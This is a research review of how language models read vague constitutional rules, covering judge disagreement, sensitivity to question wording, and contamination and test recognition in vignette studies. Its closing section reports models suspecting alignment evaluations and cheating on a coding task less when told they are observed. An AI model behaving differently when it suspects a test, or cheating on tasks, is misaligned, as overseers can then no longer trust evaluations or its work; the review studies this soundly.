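A ban on dogs is far more specific than most of what developers write in a constitution. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied vaguer rules. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and turned each into a direct requirement, such as "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit." Five downloadable models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged whether an AI's replies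 in real conversations with users complied with each rule. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so any disagreements between models did not come from random sampling.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Individual models need not depart from the rest often to produce that rate. If each of five judges independently departed from a common verdict one time in eight, they would fail to be unanimous about half the time. Disagreement was much more frequent for two rules. The models were not unanimous in 86% of conversations for the rule about humanity's benefit, and in 94% for a rule that a response must "clearly recognize" everyone's right to equality, to fair treatment and to protection from discrimination. The second figure is about how often five coin tosses would fail to all match. At the other end, the models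 split in only 21% of conversations over a rule requiring respect for freedom of thought, expression and religion.

Models probably disagree about the equality rule because most conversations have nothing to do with equality, not because they hold different views of it. If an AI helps someone with a spreadsheet and says nothing about equality, one model may judge that it complied, and another that it failed to do what the rule demands because it never "clearly recognized" a right to equal treatment. Two other results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. When they told a single model, Qwen2.5, to interpret the equality rule by several different legal methods, its verdicts hardly changed, so the choice of method does not explain the disagreement. And when they rewrote another rule, replacing a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery with a duty not to "promote or condone"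 them, nearly all the disagreement between methods vanished.

The legal methods were twelve interpretive strategies based on how American judges read statutes. "Narrow" is an instruction to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at any aim behind them. "Broad" is an instruction to serve the purpose the rule was designed for. The other ten come from more specific legal maxims. Under "negative implication", for example, anything missing from a list is read as left out deliberately, and under "surplus meaning" every word in the rule is read as adding something.

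He and colleagues gave all five models the same strategy and measured whether they then agreed more often. Their measure was entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of models giving each answer. With five models answering yes or no, the entropy is 0 if they are unanimous, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. The table shows the average for the five most divisive rules.

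| What the response must do | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, tied with harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
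| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

The best strategy for each rule reduced entropy by between a quarter and a third, leaving much of the disagreement in place. Each was the best of twelve, chosen after the results were known. No strategy was best for every rule, and negative implication helped most with two rules and least with another. A strategy can also create disagreement in conversations where the models had been unanimous. When He and colleagues subtracted this added disagreement, only the surplus meaning strategy had a net benefit for the rule about humanity's benefit.

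They also checked which strategy the models lean toward by default. For conversations in which "narrow" and "broad" led a model to opposite verdicts, they looked at which of the two matched its verdict without instructions. All five models leaned toward "broad" on average, though most leaned toward "narrow" on a few rules, including one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. In the restaurant vignettes, by contrast, text usually mattered more than purpose. The most likely explanation is that the rules are different. The words "No Dogs" are enough to decide most cases, but a reader applying "minimize existential risks for humanity" usually has to consider the rule's aim to reach a verdict. If so, it would be a mistake to describe a model as literal or purposive in general and predict its reading of a new rule from that.

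Larger models disagree too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each pair agreed 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an AI supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most to different readings of the principles and few to oversight. Agreement would probably be higher in ordinary use, because their scenarios deliberately set one value against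 another.

### Longer definitions and longer rulebooks

If vague wording causes much of the disagreement, more precise wording should reduce it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents that can run to hundreds of lines. Under the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. Under the long ones, pairs of leading models disagreed on fewer than 3. Berlin and Swanda also compared three models with three human annotators who had read the same long definition of non-violent crime. The models disagreed among themselves on 84 of every 1,000 conversations, and the annotators on 301.

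Much of the divergence between capable models comes from the rules, and developers can reduce it by writing better ones. But a long definition works by including rulings on cases in advance, such as that insults in a story with no real target are not harassment. Berlin and Swanda look for conversations on which models disagree and add a ruling for each type. This leaves fewer unforeseen cases but doesn't show what models will do with the rest, and the definition can't include a ruling on a distinction that nobody has drawn yet.

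Adding rules can also change how models interpret existing ones. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group as He, tested six models on 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's document, presented either one at a time or all together. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift between the two conditions, almost always toward leniency.

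Liao and colleagues also measured how often a model's verdict on the whole set contradicted its separate verdicts on the individual rules. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this rise comes from counting a conversation as breaking the set if it breaks any rule. A model that wrongly saw a violation in one of every hundred separate judgments would, if its errors were independent, find at least one in 44% of conversations with 57 rules. The shift in verdicts on individual rules isn't affected by this counting, and it matters more here. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan showed their models one rule per vignette, but a successor will probably read its constitution as a whole. It may therefore be more lenient than we would predict from answers about single rules. This leniency isn't necessarily a mistake, since judges also interpret a clause in light of the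 rest of a statute.

These disagreements are compatible with the high correlations in the restaurant experiments. Models from several developers tend to consider both a rule's wording and its purpose, but the weight they give each varies with the model, the rule and the surrounding text. In hard cases, a small difference in weight is enough to reverse the verdict. We can therefore use today's evidence to predict which way a rule's wording or purpose will push a model's answer much better than we can predict the answer itself.

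This evidence also comes almost entirely from rules whose terms still mean roughly what they meant when someone wrote them. "Humanity's benefit" is vague, but it was vague from the start. In the restaurant vignettes, the meaning of "dog" is always clear. It has to be, because the experimenters must decide beforehand whether each case breaks the text of the rule. They would not know how to classify a case in which a rule forbids helping to cause a death and the patient has a beating heart but no brain function, because it is unclear whether the patient is already dead.

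## Do the answers survive a change of wording?

A model's answer about such a patient is poor evidence of how a successor will answer if it depends on how the researcher phrased the question. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change with wording or format that should not matter. It matters to lawyers in practice because some judges have begun asking chatbots what the words of a contract or a sentencing rule ordinarily mean.

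### One insurance claim, nine questions

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen language models about 138 insurance scenarios. They worded the question about each scenario in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. In one scenario, Belinda, a sculptor, fills her upstairs bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Her insurance covers "Escape of Water", which the policy defines as damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. The table gives shortened versions of the questions, with the answers that a reader who thinks paint is not water should give. The last column shows how often each wording produced a verdict that differed from the same model's majority verdict on the same scenario.

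| Question | Answer meaning "not covered" | Share of all odd verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | no | 3% |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | no | 5% |
| Is Belinda not covered? | yes | 8% |
| Do you agree that she is covered? | no | 8% |
| Do you agree that she is not covered? | yes | 17% |
| Do you disagree that she is covered? | yes | 21% |
| Do you disagree that she is not covered? | no | 15% |
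| A. She is covered. B. She is not covered. | B | 14% |
| A. She is not covered. B. She is covered. | A | 8% |

Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios under nine wordings. The model reached the same verdict under all nine in only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of model and scenario. Tossing a fair coin for each verdict would have produced about 8 such pairs, since nine tosses all match about once in 256 attempts.

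Some models' answers hardly depended on the scenario. On the plainest question, the one at the top of the table, six of the fifteen models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of them gave it on all 138. Such a model looks erratic when the wording changes, because always answering "yes", or "A" when it has options, produces a verdict of "covered" under five of the wordings and "not covered" under the other four. The verdicts of the smallest model with extra training in following instructions, a version of Llama, split five to four on 129 scenarios, so it may have mostly been repeating the same answer.

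GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under all nine wordings for only 5 scenarios, but under at least seven of the nine for 125. It still often disagreed with people. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same scenarios, about 30 for each. GPT-4's answers to the plainest question matched the majority's verdict 83% of the time, the best result for any model, though the researchers had used the human answers to choose the cut-off between its "yes" and "no". A program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61%. In Belinda's case, GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people chose it.

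Much of the sensitivity to wording came from negation. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked whether it agreed with a statement, adding "not" to the statement changed how often it found for the policyholder by 46 percentage points. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026) cites several earlier benchmarks on which models handled negated sentences badly, often because they reacted to surface cues. This matters for a constitution because many of its rules are likely to be prohibitions.

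The study exaggerates the problem. The question with two negatives is hard for people too, as Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge. "Is Belinda not covered?" is ambiguous, because "yes" could mean that she is covered or that she isn't. The people in the comparison did not answer all nine wordings, so nobody knows how many of them would have been unanimous. But even without the four wordings that produced the most odd verdicts, the models were unanimous only 33% of the time, so hard wordings explain only part of the problem.

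A larger limitation is that the models Purushothama and colleagues tested, apart from GPT-4, had little training beyond the initial training on text. They chose such models deliberately, to test the US judge Kevin Newsom's suggestion that language models should be able to identify the ordinary meanings of words because they have learned from so much ordinary English. They also took each verdict from the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason before answering.

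Earlier tests had found similar instability with less control over the wording. Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that models were highly sensitive to phrasing. But some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, and the paper measured shifts in the relative probability of two answers, which can occur without changing the verdict, as when a model moves between 60% and 95% in favour of one party. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025) found that the way researchers presented the options had distorted earlier results on models' moral choices. Even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answer.

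### How much newer models have improved

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) repeated the insurance test with new human judgments, fewer wordings and a newer model, GPT-5. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it could reason before answering, but its verdicts still did not correlate well with people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, also report that leading models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, but still occasionally give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no.

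The improvement is uneven. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* compares models' answers to legal questions worded as an expert, a calm layperson and a distressed layperson would ask them. At least one of the three frontier models tested was almost completely robust to these changes, while others were noticeably sensitive, and the effects also varied by area of law. The rule experiments of Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan are consistent with this, since the newer models they tested kept the same overall pattern of judgments when the rating scale was reversed.

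The grammar of a question now rarely seems to confuse capable models, though rewording a question can change more than its grammar. It is harder to say how often grammar confuses the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-5 is no longer one of them.

### Everyday conflicts, told differently

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 2,939 posts from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each post, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. The researchers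 also changed the format of the task, and the last three rows of the table show the effect on a sample of 100 unaltered posts.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edit, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
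| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions and inferring a verdict from the advice | 55.0% |

Models also vary in their verdicts when the post is unaltered. Over three runs on the same post, GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts 96.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 86.6%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of small edits as mostly ordinary noise, which seems to understate the effect slightly. GPT-4.1's three verdicts failed to match 3.9% of the time. If a case has two plausible verdicts, a fourth run should differ from the majority of the first three at most two-thirds as often, or 2.6% of the time, but small edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

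The larger figures need more caution. For the last row, a model sorted free-form advice into the five categories, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. The persuasive cues add information, so a flip may be a reasonable response to them. Even the retellings may change the question. Two reviewers judged that all 100 altered posts they checked kept the core conflict, but the first-person version replaces "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", which is a different question. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without being an asshole. Some of the flips under retelling may therefore be responses to a real difference in meaning.

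Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two figures for these, 30.2% and 54.0%, both far higher than the 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. In one such case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her very anxious. Three of the four models said at first that no one was at fault, but all three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question. Of the flips on altered posts, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

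### Steady averages and unsteady verdicts

These results are consistent with the stable effects of text and purpose in the previous section, because an average over many cases can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

Suppose a model judges 200 vignettes. In 100 of them someone breaks the text of a rule, and in the other 100 no one does. When the researcher rewords the question, 12 verdicts in each group change from "broken" to "not broken" and 12 change the other way.

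| Vignettes | "Broken" at first | Changed to "not broken" | Changed to "broken" | "Broken" after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that break the text | 80 | 12 | 12 | 80 |
| 100 that do not | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

The effect of text is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points under both wordings, although 48 of the 200 verdicts (24%) flip from one to the other. In practice the flips would not cancel exactly. If each were equally likely to go either way, the effect would typically change by about 7 points, or by about 2 points with ten times as many vignettes.

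Some changes of wording push all the verdicts in one direction, as the negated insurance questions did. An effect measured as a difference between two averages can survive this too. If a new wording makes a model 10 points more likely to answer "broken" in both groups, the gap between them is still 60 points. The gap would not survive a wording that the model misreads so badly that it reverses its answers.

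Rewording therefore does little to undermine predictions about which way a rule's text or purpose will shift a successor's verdicts. It can seriously undermine a prediction about one patient, because it may flip that verdict and there are no others to average it with.

### Errors and unsettled readings

A flipped verdict has two possible explanations. The model may have a settled reading of the rule, meaning that it reaches one verdict under nearly any fair wording, and have made an error this time. A person who is sure that Belinda isn't covered can still trip over "Do you disagree that she is not covered?" Or the model may have no settled reading, in which case the wording helps to decide the verdict and there is nothing for the answer to be an error about. (A settled reading can still be wrong about the law or out of step with people.)

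Both seem to occur. Error explains much of the insurance data, where two-thirds of the odd verdicts came from four of the nine wordings, and where a newer model became more consistent once it could reason. Error seems to explain less of the data on moral conflicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, which flipped 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed, nearly as often as the ordinary models. The reasoning models often rechecked their conclusions, mostly on the same posts. When one model did so, the others did too 85% of the time. Verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time on posts where models rechecked in every format, and 76% of the time on posts where they never did. The models seem to have rechecked when a post was hard to judge, and thinking longer does not seem to have made it easier. If they had simply been careless, rechecking should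 have made their verdicts more stable.

*DRIP-R* (2026), a test of AI agents in retail, also suggests that a model can interpret the same policy differently from one run to the next. Agents had to resolve customers' requests under real store policies that were ambiguous about the right outcome. How often two runs of the same model reached the same resolution ranged from 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. Each run was a whole conversation, so some of the variation may come from differences in how the conversations went. But the agents followed policy better when they received a definite rule for each ambiguity, which suggests that the ambiguous policies caused part of the problem.

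Unstable answers alone, however, do not show that no settled reading is available. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Differently trained models also kept giving the same answer under various prompts. In most cases, the remaining text and a knowledge of ordinary deals were enough to settle the missing term, although the human results alone might have suggested that the contracts left it open. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed on something unusual. The analogy with value terms is limited, because each of these contracts once contained the missing term, whereas a rule about causing death never had a clause explaining how it applies to a beating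 heart without a working brain.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a successor. If today's flips are errors, a more capable successor should make fewer of them, and its verdicts should move toward the one that today's model gives under most wordings. That majority verdict would then predict the successor's verdict better than any single answer. If today's model has no settled reading, a more capable successor may not have one either, and its answers might still depend on the wording. It might instead become consistent, perhaps because its developer trained it to be, but today's even split would not help predict which verdict it would settle on. The GPT-5 result is a reason for mild caution, because reasoning made the model more consistent without bringing it close to human judgment.

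### How repeated questioning could tell them apart

One verdict, or even nine, can't show whether the model made an error or its reading is unsettled. A researcher could better tell the two apart by giving the model a hard case, such as the paint, and an easy one in the same forty wordings. The easy case might be a burst pipe that floods Belinda's kitchen. If a wording changes the verdict on the burst pipe, the model probably misunderstood the question. If the verdict stays the same for the burst pipe but varies for the paint, the model understands the wordings, and its reading of "Escape of Water" is probably unsettled for paint.

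Forty wordings are enough to detect a strong tendency. A model that has a settled reading, with an independent one-in-ten chance of erring on each wording, will give its usual verdict on about 36 of the 40, plus or minus 2. A model with no preference will give each verdict about 20 times, plus or minus 3. Distinguishing a 60% tendency from no tendency would take several hundred wordings.

The researcher should also repeat each wording, because an even split can arise in more than one way. Let *p_w* be the chance that the model answers "covered" under wording *w*, and let *p* be the average of these chances over all the wordings. The total variance of the verdicts then has two parts:

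*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p_w*(1 − *p_w*) + variance of *p_w*.

The first part is variation between repeats of the same wording, and the second is variation between wordings. If *p* is 0.5, the total is 0.25. All of it falls in the first part if the model is equally likely to give either verdict whatever the wording, and in the second if half the wordings always produce "covered" and the other half never do. In the latter case, a developer could keep this model's verdict consistent by settling on one wording of the rule, though the next model might respond to that wording differently.

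A fragmented concept could produce this second pattern. Suppose a model classifies a patient as alive whenever the question mentions a pulse, and as dead whenever it mentions the brain. Its answers would split overall but stay consistent among wordings that mention the same thing, so a researcher could detect the split's source by grouping the wordings by what they mention. The researcher could also let the model reason for longer, which should reduce errors but may leave this kind of split in place.

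All of this depends on which wordings the researcher picks. There is no natural population of ways to ask a question, so a finding that a model answers yes under 70% of wordings partly reflects the choice of wordings. If one model writes all the paraphrases, they may also share its habits of phrasing. The method assumes that the wordings all mean the same thing. That is reasonable when only the order of the answers changes, as with "covered, yes or no" and "covered, no or yes". It is much less safe for a word like "dead", because discovering that a concept has fragmented partly means discovering that phrases people used interchangeably, such as "has died" and "has no brain function left", had different meanings.

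## Do models answer the question or recognise the experiment?

A model might give the same verdict under all forty wordings because it has read about the case before. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain test items, or descriptions of the experiment and its expected results.

A model that has seen the items may repeat an answer it saw with the same vignette, which is item memorisation. A model that has read about the experiment has paradigm knowledge. A paradigm is a standard experimental set-up that researchers reuse with different content, so a model that has learned one can often infer what subjects are supposed to do even if every detail of the case is new. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it, requires even less prior exposure, because a short, tidy case followed by a demand for "yes" or "no" looks like a test.

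These problems need different remedies. New vignettes, like those Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan wrote, guard against item memorisation, but they do little about paradigm knowledge if they keep the old structure. Changing the structure helps with that, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. To prevent this, researchers would have to embed the question in what looks like an ordinary task.

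### Trolleys and parks

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, and the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web includes those arguments, along with surveys of what people say they would do. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), a study of moral bias in language models, includes a long table of variants with columns for answers and votes. Some variants involve five lobsters, five sentient robots or the chooser's own mother. A later model trained on this paper can therefore learn the usual answers along with the cases.

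Some researchers name the problem in the prompt. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) replicates a study whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem." The replication adds a version that describes the trolley, the lever and the people without the name, because the name might lead a model to repeat an answer learned in training instead of weighing one life against five. This precaution is sensible but limited, because most models would recognise the story without the name.

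The rule "no vehicles in the park" has a similar history in legal philosophy. Schneider and Anastasopoulos use it to explain legal interpretation and ask whether it covers skateboards. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the case of an ambulance. Both papers are about language models, so a model trained on them could learn the rule, the hard cases, and that researchers put such cases to models. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan also used a version of the rule.

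Much of the research on models' ethics depends on material of this kind. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 studies published between 2020 and 2025. All but three relied on fixed sets of cases, and 37 used artificial dilemmas, including one that used more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Only 14 used real-life cases. The reviewers warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available sets.

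### Naming the experiment

Researchers can test separately whether exposure changes a model's answers by varying how easy the experiment is to recognise. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with classic psychology experiments. Half of the prompts named the experiment, for example by telling the model that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and the other half presented the same task as routine work. Bose paired each framing with both the textbook version of the task and an invented version with the same structure. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, it probably isn't a standing tendency of the model. If it appears only with textbook content, the model may be recalling that experiment.

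In Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after hearing several other people, all working for the experimenter, give the same wrong answer. Participants go along with the group about 37% of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents wrote the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replied. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of made-up symbols.

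OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83.3% of the time with the textbook lines and 39.2% with the invented symbols. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, conformed less than 1% of the time in all four conditions. The table shows the size of the effect for gpt-oss-120B in this and three other experiments, with 0 meaning no effect.

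| Experiment | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the conformity task, gpt-oss-120B seems to have acted out the lesson of the experiment, which is that subjects conform. It doesn't seem to have been confused about the lines, because in replies where it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it, for instance by writing that it was following the group's consensus. Nor does it seem to have repeated a memorised statistic, since its rate of 83% is more than twice the human rate. But the task's name contains the word "conformity", and the model may have taken that as a request to conform. Bose could separate these explanations by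 giving a task the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task a study of anchoring, but has not yet run that test.

Framing is the tendency to choose a sure outcome when options are described as gains, and to gamble when the same options are described as losses. Here too, gpt-oss-120B showed the effect only when the prompt named the experiment. But the effect was larger with invented content than with the textbook story of a disease outbreak. Recall of the textbook numbers would produce the opposite pattern. We would expect this result from a model that has learned how framing experiments usually come out and applies that to any story. Bose used only one story of each kind, so the size of the difference may not mean much. Still, the effect shows that new content alone does not stop a model from using what it has learned about the experiment.

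The other experiments had different results. One tested anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it. Whether or not the prompt named the experiment, the model ignored the number when it knew the fact in question and nearly repeated it when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that this may be perfectly rational, because the number was the only information available about an invented quantity. The model never showed the sunk cost effect, the habit of continuing a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. So naming an experiment isn't always enough to make the model act it out, which counts somewhat against the idea that it treats every name as an instruction.

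A fifth experiment, on whether people favour their own group when the groups are arbitrary, produced many refusals. Naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% when taste in paintings defined the groups, and lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% when a coin toss did. Recognition can therefore change which answers a researcher has left to analyse. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable output because it couldn't handle their curly apostrophes.

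When one added sentence in the prompt named the Asch experiment and described the larger Llama model as someone who "values group harmony highly", the model conformed 46.2% of the time with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols. A researcher who had tried only the lines would have reported a fairly convincing replication of human conformity. With the same sentence, gpt-oss-120B conformed 96.7% of the time with the lines and 85.8% with the symbols, so whatever it had learned was less tied to lines.

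Bose tested three models on conformity but only gpt-oss-120B on the rest, so the contrasts in the table may be specific to that model. Neither gpt-oss-120B nor the Llama models are close to the strongest systems of late 2026. The textbook lines come from one of the most famous experiments in psychology, yet they produced no conformity in any of the three models when the experiment wasn't named. Either the models didn't recognise the experiment, or they recognised it and gave the right answer anyway. This is mildly reassuring for vignette studies, most of which don't tell the model which experiment it is in.

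That reassurance may not extend to rules. The Asch task has a correct answer that the model can give instead of the usual result. When a rule's text and purpose conflict, there often isn't one, so a model that recognises the experiment has less reason to ignore what it knows about the usual result. Bose's data don't show how much this matters. A comparable test would use old and new vignettes, each with and without a statement in the prompt that the study is about text and purpose.

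### Aiming for a score

Models may also know what a test measures without anyone telling them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested in five ways how well 21 models knew four questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. In the first three rows of the table, a higher figure means more knowledge. The last two rows give an average error in points, so a lower figure means more knowledge. The baselines for the last three rows are what guessing would produce on a questionnaire with five traits and a five-point scale.

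| Task | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | none available | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Say which trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Say how many points each option earns (error) | 1.60 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Choose the option that earns a given score (error) | 1.73 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

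The baseline in the first row is the similarity between an item and a short definition of the trait it measures. The average model did no better than this baseline, so it seems to have retained roughly what the questionnaire was about but little of its wording. GPT-5 clearly retained more.

Han and colleagues count all five tasks as evidence of contamination, which seems too strong for some of them. One item reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved." Anyone who knows the words can work out, without having seen the questionnaire, that the item measures extraversion and that a reserved person should score low on that trait. They can also work out which option to choose to reach a given score. Results on these tasks may therefore show understanding more than memory.

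The difference hardly matters, however, for measuring a tendency. A model that can tell what a question measures and how each answer will make it look can choose the impression it gives. The purpose of vignettes about rules is probably just as easy to recognise. Given the guide-dog case, a capable model can presumably guess that the case tests whether it will follow the notice or the reason for it, and it can give whichever answer it expects people to approve of.

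Han and colleagues told the models which score to reach, so their study shows that models can adjust their answers but not whether they do so unasked. The ability seems to be growing. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, missed the given score by a tenth of a point on average, compared with about three-quarters of a point for GPT-4o. Larger models generally showed more knowledge, with exceptions such as the largest of the three Qwen models, which was worse than the two smaller ones at matching items to traits.

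Human-like results can also disappear as models become more capable. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Psychology* that earlier models often showed the reasoning biases psychologists find in people, but that these biases had largely vanished from the newest models of the time. The newer models may have become better at reasoning, or they may have been trained on the trick questions along with the correct answers. Both explanations fit the results, but a model that had only learned the answers might still fail on a new trick question.

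### New cases with the important facts buried

Familiar vignettes can also make a model look better than it is by highlighting the details that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on two sets of twelve ethical cases. The first set came from published collections, and the second from unpublished stories, which GPT-4o rewrote to remove morally loaded words and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. For each case, the models and the people listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people per experiment then judged which of two responses was better on each count.

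On the published cases, none of the six models did significantly worse than people on any of the five counts, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. On the new cases, three of the six did significantly worse than people at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than people to clearly worse. The fitted scores imply that judges would prefer its list of features to a person's about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people on the new cases. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

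Kilov and colleagues raise the possibility that the models had memorised the published cases. But the new cases were unfamiliar and also had important facts that were harder to find, and the study can't show which difference made the models do worse. Testing plain and cluttered versions of both old and new cases could separate the two effects, much as Bose crossed names with content. With only twelve cases in each set, some of the drop in performance could also come from the choice of cases.

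The judges are another reason for caution. Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the judges rated their answers no higher than anyone else's. This may mean that philosophers are no better at this, or that the judges couldn't recognise a good analysis. The researchers also selected the best of several human answers for each case, which gave the human answers an advantage.

Whether the models did worse because the cases were new or because of the clutter, published vignettes overestimate how well they will do on new patients with real records. A system running a transplant list will meet unfamiliar patients, and the fact that a patient's brain still regulates one hormone may be on page nine of a lab report. Kilov and colleagues' results suggest that a successor could have a good interpretation of "death" and still fail to apply it because it overlooked the fact that made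 it relevant.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) connects this kind of evidence to a worry that Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it, and tests that score only whether an answer is acceptable can't detect this. On familiar cases, an imitation may be at least as predictable as reasoning that rests on a stable commitment. Imitation becomes a problem for prediction when a concept fragments, because the model then has no agreed answer to imitate.

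### Suspecting a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such a suspicion can affect what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative experiments on a programming task in which models were told that the task measured agents' behaviour. This line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%.

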